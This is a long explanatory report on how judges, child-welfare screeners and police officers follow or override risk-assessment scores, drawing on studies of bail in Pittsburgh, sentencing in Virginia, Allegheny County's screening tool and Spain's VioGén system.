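In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio between crack and powder cocaine. Only some judges did, so sentences became fairer on average but varied more from judge to judge. Defenders of common criteria can reply that the lasting improvements came from changing the rule. The Sentencing Commission lowered the guideline ranges for crack in the same year and soon let existing prisoners apply for shorter sentences, and in 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1. These changes reached people whose judges would never have departed from the guidelines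 on their own.

### How binding the rules were

| Scheme | Starting point | What a judge needed to depart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, from 2011 | No money bail at low or moderate risk | A reason, which could be two words on the phone | Judges granted it to anything from almost none to over 70% of these defendants |
| Federal guidelines, 1987–2005 | A range of months | An unusual circumstance and a reason that would survive an appeal | The gap between two typical judges fell from 17% to 11% |
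| Federal guidelines since *Booker* | The same range, as advice | A reason, with appeal courts giving judges more latitude | The spread between judges roughly doubled |

The federal comparison is more informative because the same courts used the same table before and after *Booker*. The main change was in the table's legal force, and the differences between judges grew. This is fairly strong evidence that common criteria reduce variation only if someone enforces them. Kentucky's experience is consistent with this, but its judges differ from federal judges in too many ways to attribute the weaker result to the weaker rule. Kentucky's judges face elections and decide on bail in minutes, while federal judges have life tenure and get a written report weeks before sentencing.

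Even a strict rule left a gap of 11%. The ranges allow judges some choice, and judges also decided disputed facts that moved a case up or down the table. Narrower ranges would have left judges less room to differ, but would also have made them treat more people with different cases alike.

### Other changes at the same time

The main weakness of a before-and-after study is that laws rarely change only one thing. House Bill 463, which ran to about 150 pages, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That would have left the courts with more serious cases, so a judge whose habits hadn't changed would have seemed stricter. Albright dropped those offences from the analysis, and the comparison with high-risk defendants removes any change that affected everyone equally. A study of raw rates would have combined the effect of the citation rule with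 any change in judges' decisions. At the federal level, Congress passed new mandatory minimums for drugs in 1986, just before the guidelines took effect, so the guidelines don't account for all of the rise in sentences.

Random assignment of cases makes judges comparable with each other at one time, but the mix of cases can still change from year to year. If one judge gives sentences 2 months longer than another in immigration cases and 10 months longer in fraud cases, the average gap is 6 months when their caseload is split evenly between the two. If immigration cases fall to a quarter of the total, the gap grows to 8 months, although neither judge has changed how they sentence.

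None of these studies tested training, because the new rules applied to all judges at once, whether or not they understood them. Yang's data offer a little evidence on experience. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced anyone under mandatory guidelines, followed the guideline range less closely than judges who had. The earlier appointees may have followed it more closely because they had learned to think in its terms, or because the Senate confirmed different kinds of people in different years. If habit explains the difference, a common rule can keep influencing judges after it stops binding them, but the effect will weaken as those judges retire.

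## How much judges with the same tool differ

Many courts assign cases to judges largely at random. Researchers relied on this to compare judges' severity in the federal sentencing studies, and the same method has since been applied to judges who use the same risk tool. It can measure how often each judge departs from the tool and, with more difficulty, whether those departures improve the judge's decisions.

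### Comparing judges who hear similar cases

Suppose two bail judges hear 600 cases each, assigned by rota. If one releases 90% of defendants and the other 75%, most of the gap must come from the judges, but chance still contributes. With 600 cases and a true release rate of 80%, a judge's observed rate can easily be 3 percentage points too high or too low, and with 100 cases it can be off by 8 points. Release rates would therefore differ somewhat even if every judge applied the same standard.

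Raw figures are harder to interpret. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Punishing Poverty*, a campaign group's report, magistrates in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, set money bail in from under 2% to 57% of their cases. That range doesn't appear to account for differences in the cases they hear. A magistrate who works Saturday nights may see quite different arrests from one who works Tuesday mornings. Researchers address this by comparing judges who cover the same kind of shift in the same period.

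### Pittsburgh's bail judges

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, measured how often judges followed a tool's recommendations for release. The data came from Pittsburgh Municipal Court between 2017 and 2019, according to *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The court assigned cases at random.

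About 15% of the judges followed the tool's release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. High-adherence judges released more than three times as many defendants as low-adherence judges, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller under judges who followed the tool more often.

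Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the stricter judges can't claim that theirs were more dangerous. The effect of making a reluctant judge follow the tool is less certain, because the judges who already follow it may differ from her in other ways that could help explain their results, such as the conditions they attach to release.

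A judge can also have a high adherence rate without paying attention to the tool. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that New York City's local tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023. A judge there who released everyone without conditions and never opened a risk report would agree with the tool 88% of the time.

When the Pittsburgh judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they gave more weight than the tool did to the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. This may sometimes be deliberate. But a judge who doesn't know that the score already includes past convictions could easily count them twice. Training on the tool could correct that mistake.

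A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how closely she followed the tool, but half of the variation was unrelated to any observed characteristic of the judges. A court that recruited all its judges from one background would therefore probably still see wide differences between them. Previous occupation also predicted only whether a judge followed the recommendation, which doesn't show whether she was right to follow it.

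### Testing a judge's overrides against the tool

A count of overrides can't show who was right, because it doesn't separate a judge's predictions from her threshold. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) separate the two by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 800 out of 1,000 people, they compare how those 800 behaved with how the 800 people with the lowest scores would have behaved.

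In this invented example, both judges hear 1,000 similar cases and the tool recommends releasing 850 people.

| | Released | Missed court or were arrested again | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 800 | 136 | 17% |
| The 800 lowest scores | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Judge B | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| The 600 lowest scores | 600 | 72 | 12% |

Judge B predicts as well as the tool but wants a stricter limit, so she detains 250 people whom the tool would release. Judge A's release rate is much closer to the tool's, but she picks the wrong people to release, which adds 3 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

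Nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate it. Some judges release almost everyone with a low score. Because their defendants resemble other judges' defendants, their results show what would have happened if stricter judges had released the low scorers they detained. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extend the trend. If 12% of those released get into trouble when judges release 80% of a group, and 13% do when judges release 90%, the estimate for releasing the whole group is 14%.

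They applied this method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool used there adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and it recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

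The overrides made decisions worse on average. At the judges' existing release rates, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The 90% figure is fairly robust and stayed between 85% and 98% when the researchers changed their methods and definitions. The comparison with drawing lots varied much more, from 8% to 92%. The 8% came from an analysis that counted people as released only if they didn't have to pay money bail. The tool never recommends money bail, but the judges imposed it in 47% of cases. Angelova and colleagues suggest that many judges were poor at predicting who could pay. For example, a judge might set bail at $2,000 to keep a dangerous man in jail, but his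 brother pays it, while a harmless man with no savings stays in jail.

The results also imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but raised the expected number who missed court or were arrested. Per 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or were arrested. Releasing the other 170 would have raised the expected number to about 147, roughly 15 more people, though the margin of error runs from no increase to about 35 more.

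The Pittsburgh study seems to support these results, but it may not be independent evidence, because it may cover the same court as Angelova and colleagues' study. Angelova and colleagues don't name their city, but their data begin in October 2016, the month in which, according to Allegheny County (2020), the county's pretrial agency introduced a re-validated tool. If the court is the same, the threefold gap in releases must mostly reflect decisions at the hearing. Angelova and colleagues count everyone released at any point before trial, including by paying bail, and on that measure the judges' release rates ranged only from just above 70% to over 95%. Many people whom the strict judges didn't release at first would then have got out later, which would help to explain why reoffending didn't differ.

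### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of the judges, or about six of the 62, beat the tool, with a margin of error from zero to about 13 judges. This is the strongest field evidence that some officials add information to a score, though it rests on very few people. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the differences between judges seem to be lasting.

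To look for reasons, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the tool, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may have been no better than the tool. Overall, the high-skill judges reduced the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5 points.

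The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar recorded characteristics. For example, both were about 14 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who wasn't. So the better judges didn't get their results by following the tool more often or by making better use of the recorded facts.

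Angelova and colleagues then used only the recorded facts to model whom each group of judges would usually release. If the high-skill judges had followed their model's predictions, they would have done slightly worse than the tool. Their actual decisions were better, so they must have gained something from facts outside the record. A defence lawyer might have told them that a defendant had family in the city. The low-skill judges did worse than they would have by following their model, apparently because what they learned in the courtroom misled them.

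This comes close to showing that the broken-leg argument holds in a real court, but only for a minority of judges. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the extra information from the results rather than observing what judges noticed. A court therefore can't yet use the better judges' insight to tell new judges which facts to look for.

One observable difference was that high-skill judges largely ignored a kind of case that made low-skill judges more cautious. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill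 ones. The defendants whom judges did release behaved no better than before, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Common decision criteria could reduce this kind of noise, because a written threshold doesn't change when a judge has a bad week. The contrast between the two groups of judges is less certain than it looks, since both estimates have wide margins of error and the difference could just about be due to chance.

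*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), the version of the study accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same 90% to 10% split. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit every court. Making all judges follow the tool would improve most of their decisions but waste the skill of the best judges.

A compromise that let only proven judges override the tool would be hard to run. A typical judge in this study released about 500 people in three and a half years, so the misconduct rate among those people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, twice the average advantage of the high-skill group. A court would need many years of cases to be confident that a particular judge qualified, and many judges would have retired or moved on by then.

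### Whether a judge's background predicts her skill

Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant link between judges' skill at overriding the tool and their years of experience, having a law degree or earlier work as a prosecutor. We would expect such a link if domain expertise made overrides better. They also found no significant link with gender, race or political party.

Police experience was the exception. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 48 points, and testing this many characteristics can produce an occasional false positive. But a second analysis, which used each judge's misconduct rate instead of the two groups, showed the same pattern with a much smaller margin of error. The researchers suggest that police work may teach people to decide fast without considering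 alternatives, but they didn't test this explanation.

The other results leave open whether experience or legal training helps. With 62 judges, the margins of error are so wide that the study could easily miss a real benefit. It also included only judges, so it can't show how they would compare with someone who knew nothing about bail. Still, the study suggests that a court shouldn't treat a law degree or ten years on the bench as proof that someone can improve on a risk score.

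Related evidence comes from New York City, where judges with a background in law enforcement tend to be stricter. Inquest, a criminal justice publication, reports that this difference varies with how much discretion the law allows. The state's 2020 bail reform requires judges to release people charged with most lower-level offences, and the difference largely disappears in those cases. When judges do set bail for a lower-level charge, those with a law enforcement background still set higher amounts. The difference is larger for violent felonies, where judges keep full discretion. This fits the case for common criteria, but the two kinds of charge differ in other ways. Former prosecutors and police officers may simply disagree with their colleagues more about violence than about theft.

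### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

Sentencing is harder to judge than bail because a sentence has several purposes. Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment is the best-studied example. In the 1990s, the state decided that people convicted of felonies must serve at least 85% of their sentences. Worried about crowded prisons, the legislature asked the state's sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders so that judges could divert them. Diversion means probation or a community punishment in place of jail, or at most a short jail term in place of prison.

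Courts across the state adopted the tool in 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines would recommend jail or prison, and excludes anyone with a violent conviction. If the score is below a cut-off, the guidelines recommend diversion, but the judge may refuse.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Those just below, who were recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people who received one.

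The tool didn't reduce the number of people behind bars. In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that after the state adopted it, the diversion rate among everyone eligible went from 34% to 33%, and the incarceration rate from 81% to 82%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the diversion rate could have risen by up to a quarter. The tool seems to have led judges to punish low scorers less and high scorers more. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

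Virginia's judges varied widely, though less than Kentucky's. According to the 2018 brief, the strictest diverted around 20% of the low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%, with a median of about 40%. County averages ranged from 15% to 72%. Virginia's judges did not draw cases at random from the same pool, as judges in the bail studies did. A judge in a county with a severe drug problem may face different offenders from a judge elsewhere, so the figures probably overstate how much the judges themselves differed.

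Virginia also had a tool for sex offenders, with the opposite purpose. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range, and a low score left the range unchanged. Sentences were 34% longer for offenders just above the cut-off than for those just below it. But average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have protected judges from political attack, as Albright suggests Kentucky's default did. If so, a score can influence officials' decisions even where the rules give it no effect.

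### What Virginia's judges knew about the tool

*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examined one state's sentencing data from 2016 and surveyed its judges. Of the offenders assessed that year, 46% were low-risk and so eligible for an alternative sentence. Judges gave one to 42% of those eligible, and the rest went to jail or prison. This low adherence could mean that judges disagreed with the tool or that they barely knew about it. The study also found extremely wide variation between judges and between judicial circuits.

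Some judges in the survey weren't fully aware that the tool was available to them. This didn't surprise Garrett and Monahan, because judges had received almost no training on it. Some who knew about it were dismissive. One reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

A strong majority of judges agreed that they should consider eligible offenders' risk of reoffending when sentencing them. A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. The sentencing data support the second view, since judges used alternative sentences more where there were more behavioural health services. If the nearest drug treatment programme has a six-month waiting list, a judge who has read the score correctly may still reluctantly send a low-risk addict to jail.

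These explanations call for different remedies, since training could help a judge who doesn't know what the worksheet is for but can't add places in treatment programmes. The survey doesn't show how much difference training would have made, because almost nobody surveyed had received any. Virginia's pretrial officers received training with their decision matrix and followed the matrix in about 80% of cases. But they were making a different decision, and they didn't have to answer for the outcome as a judge does.

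Pennsylvania had similar trouble with a sentencing tool it introduced in 2020, also to help judges identify people for alternative sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges resisted it.

### Mistakes and other aims

Virginia's tool may have failed to reduce reoffending because it predicted badly. Stevenson and Doleac found that even a tool they built themselves could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. A tool at that limit would still allow some sorting. If half of all offenders score high and half reoffend, about 59% of high scorers would reoffend, compared with 41% of low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether prison itself made high-risk people more likely to offend and found no evidence that it did.

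Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on the judges' attitude to youth. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. They estimated how the tool changed the treatment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

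| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges used the tool | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Anyone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will see many of these overrides as good decisions. The overrides made the tool less effective at preventing crime, but judges have other responsibilities too.

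This matters for studies that simulate letting a formula make the decisions. Jung and colleagues simulated a simple checklist that all judges could share. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a machine-learning model and estimated that using it could reduce crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that both studies overestimate how often judges make mistakes.

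Suppose a jail has room for 100 people, and a judge must choose between 100 defendants aged 20, each with a 40% risk of reoffending, and 100 aged 45, each with a 20% risk. A formula would jail the younger group, and about 20 of the older defendants would reoffend. The judge jails the older group, and about 40 of the younger defendants reoffend. A simulation would correctly show that the formula halves reoffending without using more cells. But the judge, who may have known both risks exactly, chose the older group because she didn't want to jail 100 people who were barely adults.

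Most of the possible improvement in prediction is available from a simple checklist whose points a clerk could add up on paper. In a simulation by Angelova and colleagues, following their city's points score instead of the judges' decisions lowered the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, and replacing the score with a machine-learning model lowered it by only another 0.4. Like other such simulations, this one assumes that judges would follow the checklist, and the evidence from Pittsburgh and Virginia suggests that many wouldn't.

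Leniency to the young is also harder to defend at a bail hearing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a judge shouldn't release a risky 20-year-old because he is young. To test whether aims like this explained their results, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool separately within groups of defendants, including by age, race and seriousness of charge. The judges who did badly overall also did badly within these groups, so a preference for young defendants can't account for much of their poor performance.

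Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The same judges performed poorly whether the researchers counted only missed hearings or only new arrests. This pattern was much weaker for violent arrests, possibly because they occurred in only about 2% of cases. A judge who cared almost entirely about preventing violence could therefore be better at it than the study suggests.

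Some of the ways judges use scores are harder to excuse as a difference in aims. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify harsh measures that helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge mentions the score only when it supports what she has already decided, her written reasons will make the tool look more influential than it was. In Virginia, the courts where the tool had the most influence were the ones where racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

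If judges gave a reason for each override, it would help a reviewer tell whether the tool lacked a fact, the judge had a different aim, or the judge made a mistake. But writing reasons takes time. In Harris County, Texas, judges had departed from pretrial officers' release recommendations up to 66% of the time. Garrett and Monahan recount that a federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system was unconstitutional but refused to make judges write 50,000 opinions a year. A form with a few codes, such as "fact missing from the tool" or "defendant's age", would take seconds to fill in.

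If the forms showed that most overrides were for young defendants, the state could decide openly how much leniency to give them and write that into the recommendation. Virginia left that decision to each judge, so the sentence of a 20-year-old with a high score depended on the judge's view of youth as well as on his own record. A written rule would still need enforcement. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a tool can deliver a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations.

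## Observation and audits in child protection and policing

Court records show how often judges depart from a risk score, but not what the judges were thinking. Decisions in child protection are easier to observe because caseworkers often discuss as a team which reports of abuse to investigate. Police officers usually assess risk unobserved, so most of what outsiders know about their use of scores comes from rules, audits and reviews of cases that went wrong.

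### What caseworkers say about a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county adopted a risk tool. As part of a larger trial, the county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For each report, the team decided whether to assign an investigator or take no action.

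Like the score in Grimon and Mills's trial, the county's score runs from 1 to 20, predicts removal from home within two years and does not use the new report. It uses 460 facts, mostly about a family's past contact with child protection and public benefits. Teams went through the family's history, read the report and reached a provisional view before they opened the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

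In the recordings, caseworkers who agreed with a score said so and moved on, and none of them questioned it. Scores near the middle frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was torn over a difficult case got an 8 and found it no help.

The score ranks children against each other, but these caseworkers seem to have read it as a scale from "no" to "yes". The same screen showed the chance of removal, which was under 5% for every score below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. An 8 therefore meant removal was unlikely, and about two-thirds of children with a 20 would stay at home. The caseworkers discussed only the score, as the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have done.

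When the score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually found a reason to discount it. Some reasons were good. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with her mother, and a caseworker pointed out that the tool had no information about the injury. Other reasons were based on a mistake. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. They could see those records on their own screens and apparently assumed that the tool had them too.

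Every caseworker had attended a compulsory three-hour course that covered where the tool's data came from. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and others didn't know which records the tool used, so an agency couldn't have relied on attendance to tell whether its caseworkers understood the tool.

A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases, both times towards more intervention. One involved cuts that might have been scratches, and a score of 16 led the team to take the doubt seriously. In the other, the team had planned no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. In the wider trial, which Eiermann and colleagues summarise, teams that saw scores were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk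 children, but no more likely to leave low-risk families alone.

Across the transcripts, the score had no clear relationship with the decision to investigate. The margin of error is wide, so a score 10 points higher could go with anything from 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The caseworkers may still have judged well, because their job was to assess the new allegation, which the score leaves out.

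The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them and may have argued more carefully than usual. The tool was also new to them, and the county has since updated it. Caseworkers with years of practice using the tool might pay more attention to the score or ignore it.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. The most studied tool by far is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016.

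Call screeners on the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. The tool estimates each child's chance of a further report and of removal from home, converts both to scores from 1 to 20, and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real records, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether experienced staff follow wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when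 overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners could protect themselves from the fault because they had the caller's account and could look up many of the administrative records themselves. If a query wrongly returned zero for a father's past contact with child protection, the score might fall, but the screener could still find the history in his file.

This doesn't prove that anyone noticed an error. A screener who never looks at the score might investigate 70% of families whose correct score is high and 30% of those whose correct score is low. When the tool correctly displays a low score, she agrees with it 70% of the time. When the fault turns a high score into a low one, she still investigates 70% of those families, so her adherence drops by 40 percentage points, to 30%, even though she hasn't noticed the error.

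De-Arteaga and colleagues partly answer this. Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, so as a group they did use the scores. They probably gave the score some weight and the family's file more. That would still be a useful protection against faults, even if no screener ever recognised that a score was wrong.

In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the test with stronger statistical methods. Screeners still departed from most of the faulty recommendations and generally avoided closing a case just because the score was too low. But they showed a slight automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval. This may be because a screener who doubted a high score had to persuade a supervisor, while one who doubted a low score could send an investigator without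 approval.

The fault happened to be useful for research, but it wasn't a randomised experiment. Most of the errors were small, and they affected only families for whom the faulty queries mattered. The screeners might have done worse with large errors, or with a fault that also corrupted the records on their own screens.

### Expertise without much knowledge of the tool

The screeners managed this although the county had told them little about how the tool worked. Researchers who interviewed them for a separate study found that their reliance on the score varied with what they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation. The screeners also knew that the tool estimated the likelihood of removal within two years, while they had to decide whether a child was safe now.

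Judging by the two counties, domain expertise can keep officials from following a wrong score even if they don't understand the tool, but it helps them much less to recognise a right one. A screener who knows the family's file can see that a score of 3 makes no sense after four serious reports. But if she doesn't know what the tool counts, she can't tell whether an unexpectedly high score reflects something she has missed or a fact she has already considered. The Douglas County caseworkers often faced this problem and usually concluded that the tool was wrong.

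Tools can also help build expertise. In interviews for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 14 of 20 child welfare staff said algorithms were useful for training caseworkers. One supervisor described going through a tool about sex trafficking with caseworkers in meetings to decide what to do next. This probably works best with a checklist whose questions staff can read, because a new caseworker can learn very little about what to look for from a number that combines 460 facts.

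### Racial gaps with and without the tool

In early 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's screeners had reduced racial disparities in the tool's advice. If the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. When screeners made the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as identification numbers that could each refer to several children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis with corrected files in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The last row of the table follows from their published numbers but is not one of their scenarios.

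| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic rule, every high-risk child | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Automatic rule, only children whose score requires a supervisor's approval to close the case | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding still held, since the screeners' gap was much smaller than that of either automatic rule. But their gap had been almost the same before the county had a tool, so they avoided the larger gap that automation would have created but didn't become noticeably fairer. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on disparities.

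The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates under automation also depends on the threshold. The first automatic rule would have investigated 58% of all children, more than the screeners did. The stricter rule would narrow the gap in percentage points but widen it in relative terms. Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to be investigated under the stricter rule, compared with 36% under the first. An agency can't know how large a disparity automation would produce until it chooses a threshold.

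The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and screeners using it were correct for 46.5%. The new figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. One problem is that a decision to investigate can make the prediction come true, because an investigator may find grounds to remove a child who would otherwise have stayed at home.

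Randomised trials can show more directly whether seeing a score changes racial gaps. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that seeing a score widened these gaps in Northampton County. In the Colorado trial, it narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. Local rules and families differ, so neither result establishes what happened in Allegheny.

### Spain's national protocol

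Spain's VioGén system comes closer to common decision criteria than anything in the American child protection studies. Police have used it since July 2007 to assess the danger to women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. By January 2025, officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, or between eight and nine per woman on average. These figures are from the interior ministry's instruction setting out the current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025).

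The officer who carries out the first enquiries also fills in the first form, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know". The officer must try to check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents. The victim is never allowed to fill in the form herself. The officer must complete an assessment before the victim leaves the police station, but can revise it for up to 72 hours as more information arrives.

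The software then assigns a risk level using fixed cut-offs, without machine learning. Each level has compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next routine assessment.

| Level | Next routine assessment due within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with court measures in force | 60 days |
| Low, without them | 90 days |

If the officer can't arrange all the required protection, she must tell someone with the power to provide it and record the problem in the system. Otherwise, a common rule can fail without anyone noticing when an overstretched police station assigns the right level but doesn't have enough patrols.

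Officers may not lower the computed level, and they may raise it only because of signs that the form's indicators don't cover. This rule applies Meehl's broken-leg example in only one direction. If a man with a long record of violence is paralysed in an accident, an officer cannot lower the level to reflect that.

The restriction makes sense if leaving a woman in danger is much worse than protecting her more than necessary. But extra protection takes up officers' time. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than the year before. If cautious officers raised the level whenever they felt uneasy, they would have less time for the women in most danger.

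Officers can also use their discretion to close a low-risk case if no criminal court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack don't exist. They also have to decide whether a threat was serious enough to tick the box for it.

### Training and oversight in VioGén

The protocol calls for "expert, proactive and rigorous" work, but the first form goes to whoever is investigating the complaint. Specialist officers take over at the first follow-up. The ministry provides a guide to interpreting each indicator. Unit heads must make sure their staff know the protocol, and the national forces must include it in their training programmes.

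The instruction sets no number of hours for any of this and no test of whether officers can assess risk, though forces may well teach risk assessment thoroughly. It clearly requires compulsory attendance, proof of passing and regular renewal only under the heading of data protection.

The ministry nevertheless expects officers to bring their own knowledge to the decision. Under the instruction, the final assessment is the officer's, whether or not she agrees with the system. In practice, officers kept the level the system computed in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 report by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms.

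One of the best-documented departures from a tool's rating involved a woman who had reported her husband to Spain's Civil Guard. The system rated her risk as low, but the officers reduced it to "not appreciated", the lowest of the five levels then in use, without making further enquiries. In 2020, the National Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023).

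Under the 2025 protocol, which took effect on 30 June that year, officers can no longer lower a risk level. The ministry has also abolished the "not appreciated" label, so "low" is now the bottom level. It explains that the old label could seem to contradict later events, because some of the women who received it went on to be seriously attacked. The name "low" should make it harder for an officer to conclude that there is no danger, but it doesn't by itself improve the prediction.

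The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 homicides had found that VioGén rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Such a review can't show how well the system sorts women by risk, because it covers only women who were killed. Suppose 85% of all assessed women were in the two lowest levels. The 43 deaths in the higher levels would then come from only 15% of the women, and their risk of being killed would be more than four times that of the others. The system would be sorting women fairly well even though most of the deaths occurred among those with low scores.

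That example shows why officers need to understand what a low score means. Few women with a low score will suffer another serious attack, but so many women have low scores that the group may include many of the eventual victims. An officer who stops asking questions after seeing "low" has therefore misunderstood the score.

Officers also send the first assessment to the judge and prosecutor, and VioGén adds a warning if it classes the case as potentially lethal. The ministry's earlier manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), states that the estimate helps professionals to decide and never proves the allegations. A judge who hasn't read the manual could mistake "high risk" for evidence that the accused man is guilty.

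### England's checklist and its unfinished replacement

Police in England and Wales have long used a tool that gives officers much more freedom than Spain's, which always computes the same risk level from identical answers. With the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence (DASH) questionnaire, an officer asks the victim a set list of questions and then uses their own judgement to grade the risk as standard, medium or high. Two officers can therefore grade identical answers differently.

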